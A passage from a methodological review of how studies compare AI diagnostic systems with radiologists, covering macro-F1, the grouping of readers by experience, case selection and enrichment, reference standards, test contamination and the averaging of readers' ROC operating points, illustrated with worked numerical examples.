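Huang and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1. The F1 score for one category combines sensitivity with the share of the reader's calls for that category that are correct. It equals twice the number of correct calls for the category, divided by the number of cases that belong in it plus the number the reader put there. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Here is an invented example of a reader classifying 500 mammograms into, for simplicity, three categories.

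| Category | Cases that belong there | Cases the reader put there | Correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 400 | 400 | 380 | 760/800 = 0.950 |
| Benign | 75 | 85 | 50 | 100/160 = 0.625 |
| Suspicious | 25 | 15 | 10 | 20/40 = 0.500 |

This reader's accuracy is 88% (440/500), and the macro-F1 is 69.2%. If the reader correctly moved two of the suspicious mammograms from "benign" to "suspicious", accuracy would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, to 88.4%, but macro-F1 would rise by 2.6 points, to 71.8%.

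In the real study, VersaMammo scored 52.94%. The seniors averaged 51.10%, the middle group 46.07% and the juniors 36.47%. Huang and colleagues described the system as matching senior radiologists, whom it outscored by 1.84 points. In the invented example, two mammograms out of 500 moved the score by more than that. The effect of a single mammogram in the real study depends on how many fell into each category, but a lead this small could easily disappear with different cases or another pair of seniors.

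Huang and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals by resampling the 500 mammograms, so the intervals show how much the scores might vary with other mammograms but not with other radiologists. It is fair to read the result as showing that the AI was about as good as these two seniors. Its lead over the two juniors was far larger, at 16.5 points, but the juniors often disagreed with each other (their kappa was 0.25, compared with 0.76 for the seniors), so their average is a poor description of a typical junior.

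### Moving one reader between groups

When groups of readers are small, the experience cut-off can decide the result. Suppose six readers interpret 100 scans, and an AI system gets 75 of them right.

| Reader | Years of experience | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 68 |
| Q | 4 | 74 |
| R | 5 | 86 |
| S | 8 | 80 |
| T | 12 | 84 |
| U | 20 | 82 |

If "junior" means under five years' experience, the juniors are P and Q, who average 71, and the system is better than the juniors. If it means up to and including five years, R is also a junior, the average rises to 76, and the system is worse than the juniors, although no reader's answers have changed. Both definitions are in use. Huang and colleagues count a radiologist with exactly five years' experience as a junior, while Zhao and colleagues put that radiologist in the middle group.

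Adding R would have changed the average of a larger group less. If ten juniors averaged 71, adding R would raise the average only to 72.4. Researchers with few readers can protect their result by fixing the cut-off before they see any scores, and by publishing each reader's score and experience so that others can regroup the readers. Nineteen of the 34 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review gave individual readers' years of experience.

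### Who takes part, and under what conditions

Readers in a study are rarely a random sample of radiologists, because researchers have to invite them and they have to agree to spend hours on test cases. Volunteers may be more confident or more interested in the task than their colleagues, which would make the human score too high. Researchers also find it easiest to recruit in their own hospital. Those readers may know the scanners, the local patients and the habits of the colleagues who supplied the reference answers. An AI system lacks these advantages unless it was trained on that hospital's scans.

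Other conditions push the human score down. Readers in a study may take less care because their mistakes don't affect patients, and a reader with 500 mammograms to finish after a day's work may hurry. Time limits affect some groups more than others. In the VersaMammo study, which let the radiologists' reading times vary, juniors took an average of 61 seconds per case without AI, seniors 52 and the middle group 38. A 45-second limit would have cut into the juniors' usual time much more than the middle group's and made the juniors look worse than they are at their own pace.

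Readers from outside the relevant specialty also lower the human score, but whether that is a fault depends on who will use the software. One chest X-ray study in the review included an emergency doctor, an anaesthetist and a lung physician. They are suitable readers for testing software that will help such doctors at night, but not for supporting a claim about radiologists. These influences work in opposite directions, and a study rarely gives enough information to tell which was stronger.

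### What regulators ask about readers

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) advises companies whose software marks possible abnormalities on scans to choose readers who represent the doctors who will use the device, and to describe the readers' qualifications, experience and training for the study. The FDA sets no minimum number of readers, but it asks companies to justify the number statistically and clinically and to provide confidence intervals that account for differences between readers. This advice is not binding, and it does not cover software that only diagnoses or only triages.

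The public sees less information than the regulator, because the summaries the FDA publishes for each device it allows on the market may, as Petrick and colleagues note, lack information that some people need. In Japan, 11 of the 12 package inserts that report tests with doctors give the readers' level of experience, often only by separating specialists from other doctors, and one gives their nationality or place of work. Kikuchi and colleagues list results by years of experience for only three products, and the cut-offs differ. The lower group has under five years for radiologists in one product and up to five years for physicians in another. Kikuchi and colleagues want package inserts to state readers' specialty, experience and location as a standard requirement.

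Vague experience labels are less of a problem in regulatory tests where each doctor reads with and without the software than in claims that AI outperforms trainees. These tests compare each doctor with himself or herself, so the comparison is fair even if the doctor's experience is mislabelled.

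## Choosing the cases and the correct answers

The choice of cases affects a comparison as much as the choice of readers. Researchers decide which scans to include in a test and which answer to treat as correct for each. Both decisions can change how far apart trainees and specialists appear to be, and where an AI system falls between them.

### Easy scans and rare diseases

Suppose a trainee, an AI system and a specialist get the following shares of scans right. All the numbers are made up.

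| Scans | Trainee | AI system | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 93% | 99% |
| Moderately hard | 75% | 85% | 90% |
| Rare diseases | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| Test set A (80% easy, 15% moderately hard, 5% rare) | 91% | 89% | 96% |
| Test set B (10% easy, 30% moderately hard, 60% rare) | 44% | 62% | 73% |

On test set A, which resembles ordinary work, the trainee scores 5 points below the specialist. On test set B, which is more like an examination, the gap is 29 points. The AI system scores slightly below the trainee on set A, but on set B its score is more than halfway from the trainee's to the specialist's. If the test contained only easy scans, the trainee and the specialist would differ by one scan in 100, and researchers would need thousands of scans to detect the difference.

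Real test sets often resemble set B. In PERFORMS, a British self-assessment scheme for people who read screening mammograms, each set has 60 challenging cases, with extra cancers included. The organisers chose them with the help of radiologists who had over 20 years' screening experience, according to *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by contrast, three radiologists rated the difficulty of published quiz cases, and the team dropped the ones that were too easy or too difficult.

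Tests tend to favour specialists when specialists choose the cases. Datta and colleagues kept only cases that both of their selecting radiologists had seen in the previous five years, which is longer than most residents have been in radiology. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, had three chest specialists check an AI-generated list of findings for each of 1,000 chest X-rays. The team kept the 381 for which at least two specialists fully agreed with the list and picked 200 of those, preferring rarer findings and X-rays with several findings. Requiring agreement makes the answers more trustworthy, but also removes many X-rays on which another chest specialist might have disagreed with the official answer.

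The source of the cases also affects AI scores. *CaseScope* (2026) tested general-purpose models on pathology images from a teaching collection and an atlas. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the exact diagnosis in 60.6% of the teaching cases but only 37.8% of the atlas cases, and two other models scored about 14 points lower on the atlas cases.

### Enriched test sets

Three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. At that rate, a test set would need about 14,000 mammograms to include 50 cancers. Researchers therefore build enriched test sets, which have a higher proportion of diseased or difficult cases than ordinary practice.

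Enrichment usually changes the kind of patient as well as the proportion with disease. A cancer that has grown large enough to cause symptoms is easier to see than one at an early stage. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* traces this idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that a test's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the severity of disease and other features of the patients. This is the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rare. The effect can be very large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of MRI for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times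 higher in studies that included patients with symptoms. (That ratio presumably refers to odds, since a percentage could hardly grow 14-fold.)

Enrichment also changes how people read. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers searching for a target in a laboratory missed 7% of targets when the target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) looked for the same effect among radiologists in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists, which raised the proportion of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session.

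| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the test (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

Chance could explain the difference in recalls of healthy women, but not the difference in missed cancers. Evans and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to radiologists raising their threshold when cancers are rare. But a threshold shift alone doesn't fit the results well. On a standard bell-curve model of the ROC curve, a shift big enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would have raised recalls of healthy women to about 42%. The radiologists may also have concentrated harder in the test, or some of the difference may be due to chance. In a laboratory study that Evans and colleagues cite, changing the proportion of diseased cases did not change the AUC.

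An AI system's threshold stays where its developers set it, regardless of how many cancers the test contains. A system with 80% sensitivity on the cancers in this study would have missed more of them than the radiologists did in the test session, but fewer than they did in the clinic. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing AUCs. They can also hide the proportion of disease from the readers, but readers who see a cancer every few cases will probably notice that this is not ordinary screening.

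### What readers lose in a test

Many studies withhold the patient's history and earlier scans, and readers in a test may also lack the full series of images and the chance to ask a colleague.

Earlier scans mainly prevent false alarms, because a spot that has looked the same for years is probably harmless. Most studies of earlier mammograms found that they improve specificity but do not affect sensitivity, according to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*. Readers tested without earlier scans therefore seem more prone to false alarms than they are at work. Leaving those scans out does not affect the performance of an AI system that only uses the current scan.

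The patient's history helps most with findings that have several possible causes. Wei and colleagues had little clinical information to go with their chest X-rays, which they list as a limitation. The specialists agreed least about airspace opacity, a hazy area that can mean infection, fluid or bleeding. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.48 for this finding but above 0.74 for most others.

Published cases often show a few selected images instead of the whole series, so someone has already found the abnormality. *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs* went further and gave models written descriptions of the imaging findings from 1,933 published cases. This tests how well a model reasons from findings to a diagnosis, but not whether it can see the findings.

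Testing radiologists without access to colleagues matters most for trainees. A resident on call can phone a senior radiologist about a doubtful scan, and a supervisor may correct the report later. An AI system that outscores residents tested alone has therefore not necessarily outperformed the supervised service that patients receive.

### Test scores and clinical performance

Gur and colleagues called the difference between reading in a study and reading for patients a "laboratory effect". In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists rated mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. On average, they had done significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035) and had differed less from one another. A laboratory study can therefore make human readers look less accurate and less consistent than they are in the clinic.

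Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) asked whether the radiologists who do best on a test also do best in practice (*Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*). They gave each of 83 American radiologists one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of the radiologists later took a fifth set. The researchers compared the scores with each radiologist's screening record.

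| | Average in practice (range) | Average on the test (range) | Rank correlation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87% (65–100%) | 69% (42–90%) | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.36) |
| Specificity | 91% (72–98%) | 74% (30–97%) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the test ranked the radiologists in the same order as their clinical records did, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The correlations were close to zero for sets with 30 cancers and highest for sets with 15 cancers, many of them subtle, where the correlation for sensitivity was 0.46. Subtle cancers probably help because almost every radiologist detects the obvious ones.

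Most of the fall in average scores came from the choice of mammograms. On the same mammograms, radiologists in ordinary practice had a sensitivity of 73% to 83%, about the same as in the test, and a specificity of 47% to 62%, lower than in the test. This apparent contradiction of the laboratory effect may also come from the choice of cases, because the low clinical specificity suggests that the sets contained many healthy women whom a radiologist had recalled. A second reader would clear some of these women even if both readers were equally skilled.

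The correlations are weak partly because each radiologist had read few mammograms with cancer. For the first four sets, the radiologists whose clinical sensitivity the researchers could estimate had read an average of 26 in three years. With so few, chance alone gives a radiologist's measured sensitivity a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so even a perfect test could not have matched the clinical ranking closely. Earlier studies that Miglioretti and colleagues review found moderate correlations, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, but differed on whether the correlation was with sensitivity or specificity.

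Test scores may also be related to later improvement. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 screening readers, and those with higher sensitivity on a test set later had larger gains in their cancer detection rate (correlation 0.69). Higher specificity was associated with smaller gains (−0.53). Both correlations would also appear if some readers were becoming more willing to recall women, so they are weak evidence that the test measured skill.

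A test set is a poor way to rank individual radiologists. The average score of a large group is more reliable because the effects of luck tend to average out, but it still reflects performance under test conditions, so an AI system that beats it may not beat the same radiologists at work.

### Where the correct answers come from

Each of the three usual reference standards has a different weakness.

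| Reference standard | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Examines the tissue itself | Exists only for patients who had a biopsy or surgery |
| Follow-up | Covers patients who never had a biopsy | Takes a year or more, and new disease can appear in the meantime |
| Expert panel | Is possible for any scan | Panel members can be wrong, often about the same scans as the readers |

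Researchers often combine them. Evans and colleagues confirmed cancers with biopsies and counted women as healthy after at least two years without cancer. Miglioretti and colleagues used cancer diagnoses and also had three breast-imaging specialists judge which women a radiologist should recall. Some harmless findings look suspicious enough to need further tests, and a radiologist who recalls a woman with such a finding has not made a mistake.

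Most conditions have no single error-free test (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*). *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) reviewed studies by 16 teams, all of which relied on radiologists' judgement for the reference standard. Five used only the clinical report, and in another study the AI system's own output influenced the reference standard. The reviewers excluded that study from their meta-analysis.

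Panels are more consistent than individuals. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays alone and then in two panels of three. The panels' majority votes agreed with each other more than individual readers did on all six findings, and discussion further improved agreement on some. Consistent panels can still be wrong, though, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that strong personalities can sway a consensus meeting.

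### When readers and panels make the same mistakes

Suppose a panel and a senior reader each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and half of the reader's errors are on scans that the panel also gets wrong. An AI system answers 95% correctly, and its errors are independent of the panel's. Here are the results for 1,000 scans.

| | Senior reader | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Right, and the panel is right | 850 | 855 |
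| Wrong, and the panel is right | 50 | 45 |
| Right, and the panel is wrong | 50 | 95 |
| Wrong, and the panel is wrong | 50 | 5 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Score against the panel | 90% | 86% |

The score counts the scans on which the reader and the panel agree, which are the first and last rows of results. The panel marks the AI system wrong on 140 scans, and on 95 of them the system was right. Even a perfect system would score only 90%, the same as the senior reader. In general,

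score = 1 − r − p + 2b

where r is the reader's error rate, p is the panel's and b is the share of scans that both get wrong.

If the senior reader's errors were independent of the panel's, the reader would have scored 82%, and the system would have led by 4 points instead of the true 5. The reader scores higher than the system once they share more than three in ten of their errors with the panel. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports the same pattern in simulations, where the estimated difference in sensitivity and specificity between two tests was badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with those of the reference standard and the other's were not.

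In most studies, nobody knows how many errors readers share with the panel, but they plausibly share many when both have similar training and look at the same faint shadow. The bias can also favour the AI system if it learned from labels by the same kind of expert. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows that a system scoring 90% against labels that are 90% correct could be perfect or could be right only 80% of the time.

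In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), the conclusion depended on which labels counted as correct. Fifty-one high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without advice from a deliberately imperfect AI system. The system had learned from labels in the same public collection that supplied the test answers. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the advice. One radiologist and two residents then regraded the X-rays and called 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that chance could explain. The panel's grades are not clearly more reliable than the original labels, because its members agreed poorly before discussion (kappa 0.18 on the full five-grade scale). A test on only 27 X-rays is also less likely to detect a real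 benefit.

The best remedy is a reference standard that does not depend on reading the same image. Resnick and colleagues recommend biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up wherever available, even if only for some cases. They prove that when an objective answer exists but nobody can obtain it, no panel size guarantees the right score, and a three-person panel can sometimes rank two systems in the wrong order when a single rater would rank them correctly. Giving the panel information that the readers lack also helps. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes a panel for a study of CT scans of the colon that read each case alongside the colonoscopy report.

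### Test cases that models may have seen before

General-purpose models learn from huge amounts of text and images from the internet, which may include published teaching cases and their answers. A radiologist may also remember a published case, but a model could have been trained on all of them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 246 radiology studies published through 2024, 99 of which tested models on publicly available data.

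Showing that a model has seen a test is difficult. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, tried four detection methods on open models. Two also flagged an older model that could not plausibly have seen the medical tests. Using the third, the researchers found that 19.8% of the images in one test closely resembled published figures, but they confirmed no exact duplicates when they checked the 20 strongest matches by eye. The fourth checks whether a model prefers the published order of a test's questions, which a model that has never seen the test should not. All five medical and general models tested preferred the published order of one public question set, and the older model did not. This is good evidence that the five models had seen that set, but it does not show how much this raised their scores.

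*Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) used teaching cases from Eurorad, a European case library, and found no worrying overlap between the models' answers and the text of the questions. This is weak reassurance, because earlier exposure to the cases could have influenced the answers without making the models repeat the text. *EarlyDx* (2026) points out that no test of a model's outputs alone can rule this out.

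*First, do NOHARM* (2025) estimates more directly how much publishing test cases can inflate scores. The researchers published 30% of their clinical cases and kept the rest private. They built two systems to exploit the published cases, one with the expert answers in its prompt and one trained on them. Both were almost perfect on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

Keeping test questions secret does not ensure that a test measures how well a model reads images. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray test, without the images. On a held-out part of the test, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in how the questions and answers were written, and the held-out questions had the same patterns. Four leading models also kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy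 on six standard tests when given no images. Testing a model without images is therefore a useful check on any claim that it reads scans better than a trainee.

Private test sets have become more common in 2026. Wei and colleagues published 100 of their chest X-rays and held back the other 100, which the Radiological Society of North America uses to test models itself. *ClinEdge* (2026) kept 28 of its 32 real patient cases private. Scores on such small sets are imprecise. If a system gets half the cases right, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way with 28 cases and about 10 with 100. By comparison, medical students and residents differed by only nine points on the children's ankle X-rays described earlier. Outsiders also can't check private cases for errors in the answer key, which is a reason to publish a comparable half, as Wei and colleagues did.

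## Averaging readers who give yes-or-no answers

An AI system that scores every scan has an ROC curve, but a doctor who answers yes or no has a single operating point. To compare the system with a group of doctors, researchers have to combine several operating points into one human result, and most have averaged the doctors' sensitivities and specificities separately. This makes the doctors look worse than they are whenever they differ in how readily they call a scan positive.

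### Why the average falls below the curve

Because an ROC curve bows upward, the average of two points on it lies on a straight line below the curve. Readers A and B from the 100-scan example are both on the AI system's curve, and their average is 70% sensitivity and 92.5% specificity. At that specificity, the system has 80% sensitivity. It therefore appears to beat the average doctor by 10 percentage points, even though it only matches each doctor at that doctor's own threshold.

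A simple model gives the size of the error. Suppose a reader's suspicion follows one bell curve for healthy scans and another of the same width for diseased scans. This is the equal-width version of the binormal model. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, a study of people judging mammograms, uses the standard formulas for working out a reader's skill and threshold from one operating point:

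d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

C = −[z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)]/2

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and Φ is its inverse. The separation d′ is the distance between the two bell curves. The threshold C is negative for a reader who calls many scans positive. The AUC is Φ(d′/√2).

Suppose an eager reader has 95% sensitivity and 64% specificity, and a reluctant reader has 64% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Both have a separation of 2 and an AUC of 0.92, and they differ only in their thresholds, which are −0.64 and +0.64. Averaging their results gives 79% sensitivity and 79% specificity, which implies a separation of only 1.64 and an AUC of 0.88. An AI system with an AUC of 0.90 would therefore appear more accurate than the average reader, although its AUC is lower than that of either reader.

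| | Specificity | Human sensitivity | AI sensitivity at the same specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager reader | 64% | 95% | 93% |
| Reluctant reader | 95% | 64% | 57% |
| Average of the two | 79% | 79% | 84% |

The system is worse than both readers but scores five points above their average. The error from averaging grows as the readers' thresholds move apart, even though their skill stays the same.

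| Sensitivities of two readers with AUC 0.92 | Average sensitivity and specificity | AUC implied by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 84% and 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| 89% and 77% | 83% | 0.91 |
| 95% and 64% | 79% | 0.88 |
| 98% and 50% | 74% | 0.82 |

A group that mixes experience levels is likely to have a larger error, because thresholds tend to shift with experience.

The 2020 BMJ review cited in *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) found averages of this kind in at least 70% of publications comparing AI with humans. Statisticians who combine studies of diagnostic tests had warned against the practice for decades, and two of them called it "not methodologically defensible". Average accuracy and average F1 have a similar problem.

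A related mistake is to compute an "AUC" from one yes-or-no operating point by joining it to the corners of the graph with straight lines. The area under those lines is just the mean of sensitivity and specificity. *Deep learning approach to femoral AVN detection in digital radiography*, a study of bone death in the hip, reports 73.5% sensitivity, 85.9% specificity and an AUC of 79.7% for the less experienced radiologist, and that AUC is the mean of the other two figures. If the reader's suspicion scores for diseased and healthy hips followed bell curves of equal width, the same point would imply an AUC of about 0.89. For the experienced radiologist, the two AUCs are 0.88 and 0.96. An AI system's AUC is computed from its full curve, so comparing it with the radiologists' reported AUCs favours the system.

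Pooling can also hide one unusual reader. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested a system that detects a folded bowel on children's X-rays. The three radiologists' pooled specificity was 77.1%, significantly below the system's 81.7%, but two of them scored above the system, at 87.2% and 89%, while the third scored 55%. The system's lead in sensitivity was much larger, 81.7% against 49.7%, and doesn't depend on one unusual reader.

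### Summary ROC curves

Researchers who combine several studies of one diagnostic test face the same difficulty, since each study may have used a different threshold. They usually fit a single curve, called a summary ROC curve, to all the studies' operating points. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer proposed doing the same for readers, treating each reader as a study. The method needs only each reader's counts of true and false positives and negatives, and standard software can fit the curve.

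One common form of the model, set out by Hamza, Arends and colleagues (2009), in *Multivariate random effects meta-analysis of diagnostic tests with multiple thresholds*, assumes a straight line on the scale of log-odds:

ln[sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity)] = α + β × ln[false positive rate/(1 − false positive rate)]

For the eager reader, the log-odds are 2.94 for sensitivity and −0.57 for the false positive rate. For the reluctant reader, they are 0.57 and −2.94. The line through these two points has β = 1 and α = 3.51, and the area under the corresponding ROC curve is 0.92, the true value for both readers. With more readers, the points scatter around the line. The recommended model is a random-effects model, which allows for real differences between readers and for chance in each reader's counts.

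Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied summary curves to well-known comparisons from 2017 to 2020. Newer systems have since replaced the ones in these studies.

| Task | Human readers | AI system's AUC | Readers' summary AUC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Any abnormality on knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937–0.969) |
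| Pneumonia on chest X-ray (CheXNet) | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66–0.83) |

The skin cancer result changes most. In the original study, Esteva and colleagues plotted an "average dermatologist" below the AI system's curve. Judged by the shape of the summary curve, only 4 of the 22 dermatologists were worse than that average point, and the group as a whole had a higher AUC than the system. But Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read the dermatologists' scores off the published graph and had no confidence interval for the system, so this is better evidence that the average was misleading than that the dermatologists outperformed the system.

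The knee study originally found no significant difference between doctors and AI, and the summary curve gives the same result. The CheXNet paper reported that the system's F1 score was significantly better than the radiologists' average. The summary curve still puts the system ahead, but with four readers and about 60 pneumonia cases, the interval around the radiologists' AUC easily includes the system's 0.77.

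Summary curves also work when readers saw different cases. In a mammography study by McKinney and colleagues, the radiologists had read different numbers of screening examinations. The average point fell below the confidence band of the summary curve, and the few radiologists who did worse than the average had read only a small share of the cases.

The largest re-analysis covered 301 people who each sorted 28 pictures of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Their experience ranged from under a year (48 people) to more than ten years (15 people). Oakden-Rayner and Palmer fitted a separate curve to each experience group, and each group's average point was well below its own curve. A group whose members use very different thresholds will have a low average, so it can look less able than an equally skilled group whose members set their thresholds more consistently. This can distort where an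 AI system ranks between trainees and specialists.

An AI system can still outperform radiologists under this method. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) used a summary curve as the main measure of five radiologists looking for hip fractures on 400 X-rays, half of them with a fracture. The system's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 (0.960–0.978) for the radiologists. The averaging error can't explain that difference, but the radiologists had no clinical information about the patients.

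### Asking doctors for confidence scores

The older way to get an ROC curve from a doctor is to ask for ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and treat each rating as a threshold. Established methods can then combine the readers' curves. Chen and Samuelson (2014), in *The average receiver operating characteristic curve in multireader multicase imaging studies*, showed how to draw an average curve whose area equals the average of the readers' AUCs. They also found that averaging the parameters of the readers' bell curves generally does not produce a curve with that area.

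The weakness is in the confidence ratings, because outside a few fields such as mammography, radiologists say whether disease is present without scoring their confidence. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 reader studies. Only six stated that they had trained readers to use the confidence scale, and only three described how the scores were distributed. Thirty studies printed a curve, but only four of those showed the underlying data points. Oakden-Rayner, in the blog version of *Docs are ROCs*, counts 31 of the 51 studies as covering tasks for which doctors don't use such scores in practice.

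Mallett and colleagues found that a reader's AUC can depend heavily on the method used to fit the ROC curve. Ten radiologists looked for polyps on colon CT scans from 107 patients, with and without software that marks possible polyps, and scored each suspected polyp from 1 to 100. They almost never scored anything they thought was harmless, so the statisticians entered zero for patients without a score. As a result, only 15% to 47% of the patients contributed to the shape of each curve, and the rest of the curve was extrapolated. For one radiologist reading without the software, three standard fitting methods gave AUCs of 0.74, 0.92 and 0.95, a range of 0.21. Published differences between two tests are typically about 0.07.

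A few false alarms could change the result as much. One radiologist had an AUC of 0.84 and two false positives, with confidence scores of 40 and 50. When the researchers changed both scores to 70, the AUC rose to 0.96, although greater confidence in false alarms should lower it.

One problem with confidence scores is that radiologists define "confidence" differently. Mallett and colleagues cite a researcher who asked radiologists what "high confidence" meant and got ten kinds of answer, including that the image was good or the finding was familiar. They also cite studies of clear-cut abnormalities in which over 90% of scores were above 89 or below 11, so the readers were in effect answering yes or no.

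Mallett and colleagues conclude that sensitivity and specificity are better measures than AUC. That is reasonable when the same doctor reads with and without software. The AUCs of two of their radiologists fell with the software, although each gained more than 20 points of sensitivity and lost 11 to 15 points of specificity, a trade that patients and doctors say they would accept. But sensitivity and specificity are harder to use for ranking an AI system among many doctors, because they again require a choice of how to average the doctors' results.

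Ratings are more defensible where doctors already use them. In *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings*, ten breast radiologists rated ultrasound examinations on the BI-RADS scale, which they also use at work. Even this scale doesn't cleanly rank suspicion, because categories 1 (normal) and 2 (benign finding) both mean the reader is confident there is no cancer. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, from perception research, instead builds a curve from yes-or-no answers and their speed, counting a fast "yes" as a confident one. In radiology, though, an answer could be slow because the scan is large, not because the reader is unsure.

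### Choosing the AI system's threshold

Researchers can compare an AI system with doctors without drawing a human curve. They set the system's threshold so that its specificity equals the doctors' and then compare sensitivities, or they match sensitivity and compare specificities. This works if they match the system to each doctor in turn, as in the worked example, where the system was two points behind the eager reader and seven behind the reluctant one. Matching the system to the average doctor reproduces the full averaging error.

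*Beyond Size and Growth* (2025), a study of lung cancer screening, compared an AI system's whole curve with that of each of the 12 radiologists who had marked at least 15 cancers. Each comparison used the scans that the radiologist had read.

Matching has a practical limit because researchers usually do it after the answers are known, whereas a hospital has to fix the threshold in advance. When Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested their hip-fracture system on X-rays from Stanford without changing its threshold, the AUC was still 0.980, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. A system can therefore rank scans as well as before but no longer have the sensitivity and specificity at which it matched or beat the radiologists.

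Many studies report a threshold with its Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, readers rated chest images from fluorography, a type of digital X-ray, on a five-point scale. Counting ratings of 4 and above as positive gave them a Youden index of 0.87. Counting 3 and above would have raised their sensitivity to 100% and cut their specificity to 82%, for an index of 0.82. The AI system's index was 0.61, lower than the readers' at either threshold.

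The Youden index gives equal weight to a point of sensitivity and a point of specificity, which is odd for screening. If 4 women in 1,000 have cancer, there are 249 healthy women for each one with cancer, so the index gives one detected cancer the same weight as 249 false alarms. Mallett and colleagues cite a survey in which women would accept 500 false alarms per detected cancer. By that preference, a threshold chosen by the Youden index would be too strict for both the system and the doctors.

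*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) objects to ROC curves altogether. A doctor deciding on treatment needs the probability that a patient with a positive result is sick, which the curve does not give. In the 100-scan example, a positive call from Reader A is right 64% of the time. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be right 7% of the time if 1 patient in 100 had the disease. The objection is sound for deciding how to use a system in a particular clinic, but weaker for comparing how well readers interpret the same set of scans.

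### Drawing a whole curve from one point

When researchers have only one human operating point, they can assume a shape for the curve and draw the rest. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this for two collections of mammograms in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. They assumed that the radiologists' curve was as lopsided as the AI system's, meaning that both had the same ratio between how far the diseased scores shift from the healthy ones and how much more widely they spread. They assumed this because the radiologists and the AI system read the same images, and because published AI and human curves have similar shapes.

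| Collection | Radiologists' sensitivity and specificity | Radiologists' AUC, shape borrowed from AI | Radiologists' AUC, equal-width bell curves | AI system's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED (United States) | 76% and 77% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CSAW-CC (Sweden) | 66% and 89% | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The fourth column is calculated from the published operating points, using the formulas for the eager and reluctant readers. The assumed shape of the curve hardly matters where sensitivity and specificity are nearly equal. But the Swedish radiologists' point is far to one side of the curve, where the assumed shape accounts for half of the system's apparent lead of 0.06.

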